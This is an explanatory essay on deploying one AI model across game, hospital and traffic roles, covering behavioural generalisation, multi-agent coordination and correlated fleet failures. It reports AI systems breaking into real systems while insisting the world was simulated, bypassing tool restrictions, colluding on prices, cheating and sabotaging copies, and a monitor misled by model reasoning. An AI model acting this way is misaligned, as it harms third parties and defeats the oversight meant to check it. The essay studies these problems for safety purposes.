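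A model trained on many jobs won't necessarily turn out as predicted. Following instructions carefully also works in every job, and in my invented example it would double just as often as reward-seeking if the scores rewarded it equally. Reward-seeking gains an advantage where the scores are wrong, so improving the scoring could matter more than reducing the variety of jobs. The outcome also depends on which traits are common before reinforcement learning begins. Geodesic, a research group, uses a toy model to illustrate "rich-get-richer" dynamics, in which those traits tend to gain the most from the training.

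Measurements of real models have given mixed results. Højmark and colleagues took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run without safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and that its users or developers wanted another, then observed which it tried to please. Later versions sided more with the grader. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the same method on the open model Olmo 3 and found no such effect. The two models differ in many ways besides the variety of their training, so neither result tests the prediction about variety directly.

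### Spreading good behaviour, and labelling the bad

If bad behaviour can spread from a narrow task, good behaviour might spread too. Researchers at OpenAI added a small amount of training on traits such as truthfulness, fairness and willingness to accept correction, using realistic situations from health, science, education and other areas. The Decoder reports that the model improved on 44 of 53 independent benchmarks, including tests of deception and cheating. The improvements also lasted when the researchers tried to make the model behave badly.

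*Beneficial Trait RL* (Samyani and Jozdien, 2026) reproduced the main results on GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, by training only an adapter on about 51,000 attempts at tasks. The effect was much weaker on two newer models, perhaps because the training data was too poor to teach them anything or because they had less room to improve.

Another remedy, inoculation prompting, changes what a model learns from bad behaviour. During training, developers tell the model that cheating is acceptable in the exercise. In Anthropic's 2025 experiments, the model then cheated just as much, but its misbehaviour elsewhere fell by 75–90%. Similarly, in the computer security class experiment, a good reason for the flawed code kept the effect from spreading. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* also mentions inoculation prompting as a way to help well-meaning motivations compete with reward-seeking during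 training.

The same approach might work for a model that plays a game villain. If every training episode makes clear that the murders are part of a game, the model is less likely to learn that murder is generally acceptable. But it may learn that anything is acceptable in a game. Patients would then be safe only as long as the model never mistook a hospital for a game. In 2026, several models made a similar mistake about real computer systems.

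### Models that took the real internet for an exercise

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests. In August, the company found a fourth incident among records that its first search had missed. It then searched about 481 million records of model activity and found no other incident as serious. In all four incidents, the model was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it access. The models were also running without the usual safeguards against cyberattacks, which is normal in such tests.

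Anthropic first attributed the incidents mainly to this error and to the models' belief that they were in a simulation. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September, it concluded that the models had also behaved badly by interpreting evidence in ways that let them continue and by pursuing the task despite possible harm.

Claude Mythos 5 was the most serious case. It published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, while repeatedly writing in its reasoning that its surroundings were simulated, despite strong evidence that they were real. When Anthropic showed separate instances of Mythos 5 individual pieces of that evidence without the rest of the session, they were much more likely to recognise a real system. When the researchers reran the session with clearer signs that it was real, Mythos 5 mostly carried on, stopping only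 when the evidence was unmistakable.

An internal research model tested whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was a complete replica. It stopped its attack when it discovered the mistake, but in most reruns it continued. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its task impossible and tried to quit eight times, but the quit command didn't work. It then entered a third party's system, apparently treating it as part of the exercise.

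Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It recognised that it had found a real company, but assumed that the company was part of the exercise because its name was nearly identical to that of the fictional target. Anthropic reran this session with various clues added:

| Clue added to the session | Reruns in which the model still acted on the real company's site |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| A record showing that the company had existed for years | 67% |
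| A notice on the site forbidding access | 23%, nearly all of it only reading |
| An instruction from the operator forbidding access | 0% |

Evidence that the model lacked permission made a large difference, while more evidence that the company was real made almost none. Similarly, a nurse robot could recognise that a patient is real and still wrongly assume it has permission to give an injection.

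Anthropic found no single root cause. One possibility is that the model learned to assume it was in a simulation whenever it was unsure, because many of its training environments were simulations. In one training episode, Mythos 5 paid for a ticket with a colleague's card and reasoned that this was fine in a sandbox (an isolated test environment). Mythos 5 used this kind of excuse for reckless or dishonest acts in only about 0.025% of its training episodes, and did so less often as training went on.

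Newer models misbehave less often. In 150 simulated runs of a similar test, Claude Opus 5 took a severely harmful action in 31% and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33%, compared with 82% for Mythos 5. The two newer models did so only after writing, correctly, that the situation was simulated, so the test can't show how often they would do the same in a real system.

Other cases don't depend on confusion about reality. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a UK AI Security Institute test in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet, which the testers had deliberately let it access. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described Claude exploiting a basic software flaw, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, and getting around restrictions on data or on its own tools.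 Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic called the real-world impact minimal and considered these cases much less severe than the break-ins. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that the company has cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

### A signal the model can't argue with

A model that works both in games and on real machines can't safely decide which it is in from appearances alone. Developers try to make simulators look like the real world, because skills then carry over better to real robots, so every improvement also removes clues. The model's own experience can mislead it too. By Bayes' rule, its odds of being in the real world should be

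P(real | E) / P(sim | E) = [P(real) / P(sim)] × [P(E | real) / P(E | sim)]

where E is what it observes. Suppose one in 1,000 of its past sessions was real, and it now observes something 100 times as likely in a real hospital as in a simulated one. The odds are 1/999 × 100, or about one in ten, which gives a probability of 9% that the patient is real. A model that reasoned perfectly would still conclude that it was probably in a simulation.

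A cautious model would still treat the patient as real, because a 9% chance of injuring someone is far too high. But a model playing a villain would be useless if it were that cautious with every character in a game. It therefore needs a trustworthy sign that it is in a game, and without one, any model should treat the people in front of it as real.

This signal would be better coming from the equipment than from the instructions, which were false in all four incidents. The game's server could attach a code that players can't forge, and the hospital robot's controller could reject commands from any session carrying that code. An AI playing a villain then couldn't move the robot's arm, even if it was completely wrong about its situation.

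Labelling a hospital as a simulation is the more dangerous false signal, because it could kill someone. Labelling a simulation as real might spoil a game or waste a test, but researchers have a good reason to do it, since they want to know how a model behaves when the stakes appear real. If most sessions labelled "real" turned out to be tests, though, a model might learn to ignore the label.

A safety monitor shouldn't treat the model's own account as evidence either. When Anthropic tested one of its monitors on the Mythos 5 session, the monitor flagged about 1% of the actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%.

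### One model or several

The case for separate models is that a nursing model that was never trained to play villains has less harmful behaviour to carry over. It will still have some, because its base model was trained on ordinary text, which includes many crime novels. Separate models also prevent the needs of one job from determining how the AI behaves in another. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of which was trained to accept that some tasks are impossible. The company released the other because its staff found it much more usable, and it now thinks that leaving out this training was a mistake. If the same weights had also run hospital robots, a choice made for convenience in office work would have affected how the robots behaved too.

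However, a single model with consistent values might do less harm when it misjudges its situation than one that follows separate rules for games and hospitals. If it avoids cruelty because it cares about the people affected, mistaking a ward for a game matters less. *Claude's Constitution* takes this view, comparing Claude to an actor who can play many parts while keeping the same underlying values. Separate models would each need their own safety training, and a narrow traffic model might never learn why an ambulance matters more than a short queue.

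Consistent values are hard to verify. RLHF Book's *Lecture 13* explains that a constitution is an input to training, not a statement of how the finished model will behave. OpenAI's results show that good traits can spread widely, but nine of the 53 benchmarks showed no improvement. None of this work tested a model that both does nursing work and plays villains.

The most useful boundary is probably between fiction and reality rather than between individual jobs. Nurses, surgeons and traffic controllers all need honesty, caution and respect for limits on what they may do, so practice in one of these jobs could help with the others. Developers can run a convincing villain on a separate variant of the model at little extra cost, with no connection to a real robot or traffic signal. They would then have to keep recordings of the villain's games out of the training data for later hospital models.

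## Whether many instances act as one agent

Keeping a game villain's behaviour out of a hospital requires limiting the connections between roles. Some connections are still useful, because a nurse robot can do its job better if it can find out that a street has closed. With enough connections, thousands of instances might act as one agent. For that to happen, information that reaches one instance must be able to change what the others do, and they must all work towards the same goal. Running on identical weights does not guarantee that the instances meet either condition.

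### Messages between instances

Robots that run the same model can already divide a job. With DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2, the humanoid Apollo 2 and a pair of Franka arms hand parts of a task to each other through what Hansen and Xu call "a shared semantic understanding". Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2* describes teams of two robots, and MindStudio reports that each robot runs its own copy of the model. Hansen and Xu give no success rate for the teamwork.

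In *Grounded Deliberations Help Multi-Robot Teams Collaborate on High-Stakes Tasks*, Teymoorianfard, Mahmud and colleagues (2026) measured how well simulated robots combine information. Each of three robots had its own camera view and usually a fact that the others lacked. The robots exchanged messages for up to ten rounds, then voted on whether an everyday task was safe. In one case, they had to decide whether to serve a sandwich. The first robot had a note that black dots meant spoiled fruit, but only the third could see a spotted tomato. The first robot never mentioned the note, and the team decided to serve the sandwich.

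A team that always refused would have had an accuracy of 50%. Across five models, average accuracy was 75% in the kitchen, 61% in the living room and 49% in the bedroom, where the robots also had to search for missing facts. GPT-5.6 luna's accuracy in the living room rose from 55% to 100% when every robot received all the images and notes, which shows that the model could do the reasoning but its copies had failed to combine the facts.

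A fixed procedure raised accuracy by up to 42 percentage points. The robots first asked about what they couldn't see and shared their facts before voting. They then marked each safety condition as satisfied, failed or unknown, and discussed the result. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon hardly needed the procedure in the homes, but it added 8 and 17 points, respectively, in a simulated hospital, where the robots had to decide whether a patient could safely enter an MRI scanner.

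*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a much larger team, in which one instance led 999 others in writing a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. Anthropic's first such proof took dozens of instances and a researcher 11 days, and early attempts at it failed because the instances lost track of the project's state. The new team started with 47 results from the earlier proof, so the times aren't directly comparable. The instances also didn't have to trust each other's work, because a computer could check every step, whereas a nurse robot's report that a patient has eaten is harder to check.

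Teams do worse when their members' work overlaps. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes swarms of 10 to 80 agents that spent 12 hours building a computer game. With older models, the agents' changes often conflicted, and the share of changes that reached the finished program fell as the swarm grew. Agents running most newer models avoided conflicts by rarely editing one another's files. Only Sonnet 5 agents shared work and still had a high share of their changes accepted, and the games were bad whichever model built them.

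If all n instances can message one another, there are n(n − 1)/2 possible conversations, or 499,500 for 1,000 instances. If they communicate only through a single leader, there are 999. The coding company Cursor found that agents without a hierarchy avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes. Agents can also create a hierarchy themselves. In Y Combinator's *Agents in Games* (2026), 50 instances of GPT-6.1 Sol played Minecraft characters for three hours. The character listed first in their directory, Ada, became the leader, and the others asked Ada for approval. They sent about 5,900 messages but spent the run in crowded shelters, rationing food.

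### Shared memory

With a shared memory, an instance can use information that nobody thought to send it. But two nurse robots that both read "bed 4 needs a tablet" may each give one. A database can prevent this by letting only one robot claim each task. Martin's 1,000 instances claimed their work this way. A badly designed method can slow the work, though. Cursor's agents at first held on to a shared file for so long that twenty of them worked only as fast as two or three.

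In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) tested teams in a simulated clinic with no free appointments. Urgent patients called during the morning, and fitting one in meant rebooking a routine patient. In one arrangement, a single instance served every caller. In another, each caller had a separate instance, and these 17 to 52 instances could send messages and use shared patient notes. In a related test, instances shared a computing budget. The table compares these results with the living-room test.

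| Task | Model | Facts spread across instances | All the facts together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a living room is safe | GPT-5.6 luna | 55% | 100% |
| Same task | Sonnet 4.6 | 60% | 88% |
| Clinic, with each patient's details arriving over several calls | GPT-5.6-sol | 56.9% | 92.6% |
| Same task | Opus 5 | 70.2% | 84.6% |
| Dividing a computing budget | Opus 5 | 30% of the best possible value | 64% |

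In the clinic, being able to send messages sometimes made teams less successful. Opus 5 teams succeeded 81.0% of the time with only the shared notes and calendar, but 69.5% of the time when they could also send messages. Missing information wasn't the main cause of failure. When an Opus 5 team failed a patient whose details had arrived in pieces, at least one instance had all the urgent facts by the end in 80% of cases, but the patient still didn't get an appointment.

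Clearer instructions prevented most of these failures. Paliskara and colleagues told every instance to book urgent patients for the same day, to act on information from relatives, and to make the booking before ending the call. The success rate for separate instances of Opus 5 across all the clinic scenarios then rose from 70.5% to 95.3%, compared with 84.3% for a single instance. Separate instances can therefore do connected work well, but someone may have to write the procedure for them.

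Robots are further behind. *When Multi-Robot Systems Meet Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that multi-robot systems are not yet collective agents. They often depend on a central coordinator, and not every robot reads from and writes to a lasting shared memory.

### Learning that reaches every copy

A robot's experience can also reach others through their weights, normally between versions of a model rather than while the robots work. The developer collects recordings, trains the model on the useful ones, tests it and copies the new weights to the fleet. A robot in Leeds might then handle a new type of bed rail because the model was trained on recordings of a robot in Lyon struggling with it.

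Suppose N robots start from the same weights W, and each calculates a gradient gⱼ from its own recordings. The developer can combine them in one update:

W′ = W − (η/N) Σⱼ gⱼ

If the robots start with the same weights and each contributes the same amount of data, averaging their gradients is identical to one training step on all the recordings together. Developers already train large models on thousands of chips this way. But if each robot first trains alone for weeks, their later gradients come from different weights. Adding up their changes is then no longer the same as training on the pooled data, and it may damage skills.

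This problem came up in an online debate about compute overhang, the idea that the chips used to train a model can afterwards run an enormous number of copies. The opening argument took the roughly 24,000 chips that trained Meta's Llama 3 70B. It assumed that each chip produces 2,000 tokens a second and each copy needs 40:

24,000 × 2,000 / 40 = 1.2 million copies

According to this argument, the copies would cooperate better than people do, because they could use the same fine-tuning and understand one another's text. A critic replied that a million separately trained specialists can't merge into one model without losing skill, and that a million identical copies would lack the benefits of specialising. Another participant answered that the copies don't need to train separately. Each could send its rare, difficult examples to a central cluster and download small updates, so none would be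 more than a few hours behind.

Participants also disagreed about how many copies could run, because each one needs chip memory for its own context. One participant estimated that a million copies of a model with 100 trillion weights would need about ten million chips.

The central-cluster proposal solves the merging problem for identical copies, but it suits an office assistant better than a surgical robot. *When Multi-Robot Systems Meet Agentic AI* notes that developers still find it hard to validate experience reused across different bodies. A hospital also can't accept new weights every few hours if significant changes need a safety review.

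### The same choice without contact

Identical instances can also match each other's actions without any connection. Suppose two nurse robots lose their network while each is carrying half of a patient hoist. They can meet at the north lift or the south lift. If they choose the same one, each scores 10 points, and otherwise they score nothing. If each independently chooses north with probability p, the chance that they meet is

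P(meet) = p² + (1 − p)²

If two copies independently choose between two meeting places, and each picks the first with probability p, they have a 50% chance of meeting when p is 0.5 and an 82% chance when p is 0.9. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so even identical copies can choose differently. If the operator turns the randomness off and the copies have identical contexts, they always meet.

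A small difference in context can reverse the result. Suppose each robot goes to the first lift on its list, but one list starts with the north lift and the other with the south lift. The robots then go to different lifts and don't meet, even though they reason identically.

Sameness is also a drawback when the robots need to split up. If two robots have to check different wards, identical copies with identical contexts always go to the same one, while two people tossing coins would separate half the time. The robots need a rule based on some difference between them, such as that the one with the lower serial number takes the north ward.

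Instances of the same model can make the same choice without exchanging messages, so a bad choice can spread across a fleet. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents gave their separate branches of a shared program the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In another, agents competing for a limited job queue flooded it, and one run had 2.4 million requests and only 117 accepted jobs. The Minecraft characters cut down almost every tree within reach in 90 seconds.

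Matching choices can also leave everyone worse off. In a prisoner's dilemma, two players might get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5. One argument is that perfect copies should cooperate, because they will choose alike and can only get 3 each or 1 each. In Anthropic's repeated version of the game, the agents settled on the same strategy, but it led them all to defect at the same time.

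### Whether models recognise and favour their copies

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported in 2024 that language models could often distinguish their own writing from that of people and other models. The better a model was at this, the more it tended to favour its own text when grading. But preferring a familiar style is a much weaker tendency than helping a copy at someone else's expense.

Some evidence suggests that copies deliberately work together. *NO CONSUMER SEEK IDEA* (Policy Tensor, 2026) quotes an investigation by the evaluation group METR, which found that some OpenAI agents with the same task teamed up with their "exact duplicates" to solve it or cheat on it.

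Anthropic also tested for collusion by having groups of three to eight agents run competing shops with identical costs, each aiming to maximise its own profit. The agents agreed on minimum prices by the third round when they had a private channel, and still used a public list to match prices to the penny when they didn't. Each shop could gain from higher prices whoever its rivals were, so the result doesn't show that agents are loyal to copies of themselves. To test that, researchers would have to give mixed groups of models the same instructions and check whether they colluded less.

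The clearest evidence that copies of a model are not automatically loyal to one another comes from an experiment that gave them conflicting orders. Three instances of one model each had to rewrite the same program in a different language, and at first none had any information about the others. The copies soon treated one another as hostile and sabotaged one another's work. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of 120 runs ended in a truce, but with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs ended with one copy forcing the others out or with no settlement.

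### Whether shared weights mean shared goals

People who expect copies to cooperate by default point out that training gives them the same values and ways of reasoning. They can easily understand one another and predict how the others will respond to an offer. Those who expect copies to behave as different agents emphasise their separate contexts, instructions and users. The critic in the compute debate accepted that a billion copies would bring major changes but doubted that they would form a single coherent superintelligence.

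Whether copies of a model act as one agent depends largely on what kind of goal their shared weights contain. If the goal is for as few patients as possible to come to harm, every copy works toward the same outcome. If the goal is for each copy to complete its own task, copies can compete even when their goals are worded identically. For example, two identical nurse robots with different patients compete if each has the goal "get my patient the last appointment".

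Current models seem to have both kinds. The fight over programming languages began with each copy pursuing its own task, but most Mythos 5 copies later found a settlement they could all accept. In several runs, they held a contest between the languages, and the copies whose languages lost gave up their users' instructions. Better cooperation between copies can therefore mean worse service for their users, and it is also relevant to whether operators could lose control of a fleet.

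Different models running the same kind of job also behaved differently. When Paliskara and colleagues had instances share a computing budget, the GPT and Qwen instances cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per run, while the Opus 5 instances never did. Larger teams were also less active. The share of Sonnet 5 instances that ever acted fell from 66% to 10% as teams grew from 4 to 16. Adding a leader improved the Claude teams' results at every size. So at present, how far copies act together depends at least as much on the model, the instructions and the chain of command as on having the same weights.

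### Why one instance doesn't have to watch everything

Putting all the facts together worked better each time in the table of team results, but those facts all concerned one decision or one shared resource, so the results don't necessarily favour a single stream for separate jobs. Most of a nurse's work has nothing to do with the traffic lights, and when it does, a short message is usually enough. For example, "Hill Street closed until noon" contains everything the ward needs to know about the flood. It takes up 232 bits, about 15,000 times less than a robot's three camera images, which take up about 3.6 million bits before compression.

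A single stream would also take more computation. Language models use attention to relate each token to earlier ones, and in its basic form the computation needed to read n tokens grows roughly with n². Reading k separate contexts of n tokens therefore takes about k·n² units, while reading them as one takes (kn)², or k times as much. For the hospital's 52 robots, that would be 52 times the computation, most of it spent comparing one robot's surroundings with another's. A fault or delay in the stream would also affect every role at once.

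Current systems keep each instance's context separate. Each of Martin's 1,000 instances had its own isolated workspace, and a server that batches requests from many robots still processes each robot's data separately. The centralised mode of *MECoBench* (2026), a test for teams in simulated 3D environments, comes closest to a single stream. A leader receives a combined image of every agent's view and gives each agent one instruction for its next step. The agents still carry out the steps themselves, and they all work on the same task.

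Some decisions do need facts from several places in one context. If the flood leaves one open road and two ambulances need it, which should go first depends on the patients' conditions as well as the traffic. A planner could start a new session with only those facts, choose the order, send it to the ward and the traffic controller, and end the session.

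## Faults that strike every role at once

A false entry in a shared memory can mislead every robot that uses it, but instances can also fail together when they aren't connected to each other. A nurse robot in Leeds and a traffic controller in Lyon might stop on the same morning because they run the same weights, received the same update or depend on the same data centre. Engineers call it correlated failure when many units fail at the same time from a shared cause.

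### The same average, but a much worse day

Suppose a company has 10,000 robots, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing on any given day. If the failures are independent, about one robot fails per day. The chance of exactly k failures is roughly

P(k) ≈ e⁻¹ / k!

On 37% of days, no robots fail, and more than six fail on only about one day in 12,000. A backup team that can take over from six robots will almost always be big enough.

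Now suppose that every failure has the same trigger, which has a 1 in 10,000 chance of occurring each day. The average is still one failure a day, but the company loses all 10,000 robots at once, on average every 27 years. The same backup team can replace only six of the 10,000. If one person needs an hour to restart each robot, six people working without a break would take almost ten weeks.

The danger may not show up in past records. A fleet with a single shared trigger has a 69% chance of going ten years without any failure, so it would probably look more reliable than one with independent faults.

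Most real fleets are somewhere in between. If p is each robot's chance of failing and ρ is the correlation between the failures of any two robots, the standard deviation of the number of failures per day among N robots is

σ = √( N p (1 − p) [1 + (N − 1)ρ] )

For this fleet, σ is 1 when ρ is 0, about 10 when ρ is 0.01, and 100 when ρ is 1. A correlation too small to notice between two robots can therefore make bad days much worse in a fleet of thousands.

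Failures in different roles can also make each other worse. If the nurse robots stop, the hospital calls in staff from home, but those staff may be stuck in traffic for hours if the AI traffic controller has stopped too.

### How far each shared cause reaches

| Shared cause | What it can reach | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| A flaw in the weights | Every instance of those weights, in any role | Only instances that meet the triggering input fail |
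| A bad update | Every machine that installs it | Releasing it in stages; operators who can delay it |
| A data centre or network fault | Everything it serves, even if the models are different | A second site; control on the robot itself |
| The maker's instructions | Every product that includes them, possibly across several models | Rules for individual sites; checks outside the model |
| An attack that works on one copy | Every similar copy the attacker can reach | Restricted access; force limits and checking programs |

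Of these causes, a flaw in the weights depends most on the roles being similar. In June 2026, Waymo recalled almost its whole fleet of robotaxis after several drove past ramp closures into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). Thousands of cars were at risk, but only those that came to a closed ramp had trouble. A nurse robot with the same flaw might never meet the situation that triggers it. A data centre fault, by contrast, can stop both the nurse robot and the robotaxi whatever they are doing.

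### A backup with the same software

On 28 August 2023, the flight plan for a single flight from Los Angeles to Paris stopped the automatic processing of flight plans for British airspace (Civil Aviation Authority, *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc’s Flight Planning System Failure*, 2024).

Software at NATS had to find where the route entered and left British airspace. For the exit, it chose a point with the code DVL, which stood for Deauville in France. But the DVL in the airline's original plan was Devil's Lake in North Dakota. According to the data, the aircraft would leave British airspace long before entering it. The software shut itself down, as its designers intended, so that false data couldn't reach the controllers. The backup then took over, processed the same plan and shut down for the same reason. All this took about 20 seconds.

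The two systems were in separate rooms, with separate power supplies and data feeds. This protected them against a fire or a broken cable, but they ran identical software. If each system is down a fraction p of the time, and a fraction β of that comes from shared causes, the chance that both are down is roughly

P(both) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)²

If two systems were each down one hour in 1,000 and their failures had no shared causes, both would be down at the same time one hour in a million. If a tenth of the failures had a shared cause, both would be down about one hour in 10,000.

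Staff could enter flight plans by hand, but they managed about 60 an hour instead of the usual 800. Each time engineers reconnected the system, a queue sent it the same flight plan and it shut down again. They called the manufacturer only after more than four hours, and it then found the solution in about 30 minutes.

The failure affected more than 700,000 people and probably cost £75 million to £100 million in total. Nobody reported a safety incident as a direct result. Military flights continued largely as normal, because their controllers didn't use the system.

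### An update that lasted 78 minutes

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty file to Windows computers that used its software. Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update* reports that the file was live only from 04:09 to 05:27 UTC. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million devices crashed, less than 1% of all Windows machines, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*. The crashes caused major disruption at hospitals and airlines, among other organisations. An AI model with a small market share could do similar damage if enough hospitals used it.

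Withdrawing the file didn't repair computers already stuck in a restart loop. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), it took until 29 July for about 99% of its Windows installations to be back online. Computers running Linux or macOS were unaffected because they did not use the file, as CrowdStrike's *Technical Details* explains.

### Rival models in the same building

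Buying models from different companies doesn't protect against a failure in hardware they share. On 3 September 2026, SpaceXAI's Grok was down for three and a half hours after an outage at the company's data centre in Memphis. Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026) notes that Anthropic, which rents chips from SpaceXAI, had problems with several Claude models at about the same time. ChatGPT did too, though OpenAI blamed a routing error. eWeek's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* puts the overlap between the ChatGPT, Claude and Grok problems at 93 minutes.

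None of the companies linked the incidents, so the overlap may have been partly a coincidence. But Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) lists Anthropic, Cursor and SpaceXAI as users of the same Memphis data centre, so a hospital that paid for two competing planners could lose both to one electrical fault.

Switching between one company's models offers even less protection. On 23 November 2026, errors affected Anthropic's largest and smallest current models at the same time for 1 hour 18 minutes, according to IsAIDownNow's *Claude problems on 23 November 2026* (2026).

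A robot fleet had a similar outage on 31 March 2026, when at least 100 of Baidu's robotaxis stopped on the roads of Wuhan. Police blamed a "system failure" and reported no injuries, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) describes a passenger who spent nearly two hours on a 20-minute journey and got no answer from the help line.

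The outage also affected companies whose cars had kept working. China stopped issuing new permits for self-driving vehicles, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Reuters' *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage, Bloomberg News reports* (2026), so Baidu's competitors could not enlarge their fleets either. Some cities later resumed issuing permits. If regulators reacted the same way to a failure of nurse robots, hospitals could lose access to working models too.

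### A cautious rule in a large fleet

A rule sensible for one machine can cause trouble when hundreds follow it at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's robotaxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes they also ask remote staff for confirmation and wait for a reply. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced this check as a precaution early in its deployment. The check had worked during smaller power cuts.

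In a filing to its California regulator, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. Few problems occurred until about 5 p.m., when requests rose far above their usual level and replies slowed. Some cars stood waiting at junctions, and the company suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. The cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, though not all of these were at dark signals. In over 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself.

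The delay still affected other road users. City officials complained that stalled cars had blocked emergency crews and public transport (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). Some robotaxis were also blocking other robotaxis, according to an analysis from Stanford CIS. Staff may have to free such cars in a particular order, which is hard if they handle each one separately.

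Suppose a remote team can answer 40 requests a minute from cars and normally receives 20. If a power cut raises this to 60, the backlog grows by 20 a minute. After half an hour, 600 cars are waiting, and the last in line will wait 15 minutes. This happens even though the staff are working as fast as before and every car is following its instructions correctly.

A hospital could have the same problem if its robots' maker told them all to stop and call a nurse whenever the lights went out. This could happen even if the weights weren't faulty and the robots exchanged no information.

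### Attacks

Researchers have manipulated robots run by language models into harmful actions that the models should have refused. If many robots run identical copies of one model, an attack that works on one may work on many of the others.

Attacks also can't be treated as random failures when calculating risk, because a person chooses when they happen. A fault that occurs by chance on one day in 10,000 is unlikely to coincide with a flood, but an attacker can wait for one. The attacker still has to reach each robot, and a force limit in the arm's own controller applies whatever instruction the model has accepted.

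### Whether different models make different mistakes

Using several models protects a hospital only if they fail on different occasions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested this with multiple-choice questions. It counted how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both answered a question wrongly.

| Set of answers | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
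|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company, or with the same basic architecture, had more mistakes in common. More accurate models did too, even when they came from different companies. This makes it harder for a hospital to find two very good models with different weaknesses.

Some of the overlap may have innocent explanations. One wrong answer is often more plausible than the others, and people as well as models tend to pick it. If the answer key is wrong, two models that give the true answer will be counted as making the same error. This would affect the most accurate models most.

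Forecasting gives a similar result. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared predictions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. The typical range among human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3. If n forecasters are equally accurate and the correlation between their errors is ρ, averaging their forecasts leaves a fraction

ρ + (1 − ρ)/n

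of the original error variance. For the three models, that is about 0.85, so consulting all three removes only 15% of the variance. Three forecasters with independent errors would remove 67%, and three people with a correlation of 0.2 would remove 53%.

Both studies used text questions and models that are now old. Neither tested whether two robot policies fail at the same tasks, such as picking up a particular cup. Movement errors may overlap less because the policies learn from different robots. The results apply more directly to planners, which are language models.

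### Why everyone may choose the same model

Algorithmic monoculture is a situation in which many decision-makers rely on one algorithm. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan analysed it in 2021 with a model of firms hiring from the same applicants. Each firm can use a shared algorithm or its own, less accurate judgement. The algorithm can be the better choice for each firm and still leave the firms as a group with worse employees than if they had all judged for themselves. A firm that judges independently may find a good applicant whom the algorithm ranked too low, while another firm using the same algorithm would repeat the error.

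Kim, Garg and colleagues simulated a job market in which each firm interviews the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms chose at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Monoculture, in which firms share one algorithm, isn't necessarily bad for applicants overall. Peng and Garg argue that firms hire about the same number of people with or without it, and that applicants who do well with the shared algorithm receive more offers.

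Hospitals face a similar conflict over robots that stop working, although the theory is about wrong decisions. Suppose model A fails one day in 1,000 and model B one day in 500. Two neighbouring hospitals would each prefer A, but if both use it, they lose their robots on the same days and neither can take the other's patients. If one uses B instead and the failures are independent, both lose their robots on only one day in 500,000, but at least one hospital loses its robots on about three times as many days as when both use A. The mixture is better for the region if losing both hospitals' robots is more than about three times as bad as losing one hospital's. Neither hospital has much reason to buy the less reliable model for the other's benefit, so a regulator or insurer might have to provide an incentive.

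### What protection costs

Running different models in parallel costs money and makes the system more complicated. A second planner as large as the first would raise the 52-robot hospital's total from 19 chips to 31, and the hospital would need a rule for when the planners disagreed. NATS said the main costs of running different software in a backup were development, integration and safety testing. It uses different backup software for radio and radar, where failure is most dangerous, but did not do so for flight plans.

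A simpler backup may be more useful than a second large model. For example, a stored timetable for traffic lights can't adjust to a flood, but it is cheap enough to install at every junction and won't have learned the same mistake as the AI controller.

Releasing updates in stages limits the damage from faults that appear quickly. If CrowdStrike's file had gone to 1% of the affected machines first, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024) lists extra deployment stages and acceptance checks among the changes the company made afterwards.

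Staging is much less effective against rare faults. If an update goes to 100 robots for a day and each has probability q of showing the fault, the chance of seeing it at least once is

1 − (1 − q)¹⁰⁰

This probability is 99.4% when q is 5%, but only 1% when q is one in 10,000. The NATS software had processed over 15 million flight plans before one stopped it. Releasing updates in stages also delays repairs, so most of the fleet keeps any known flaw for longer.

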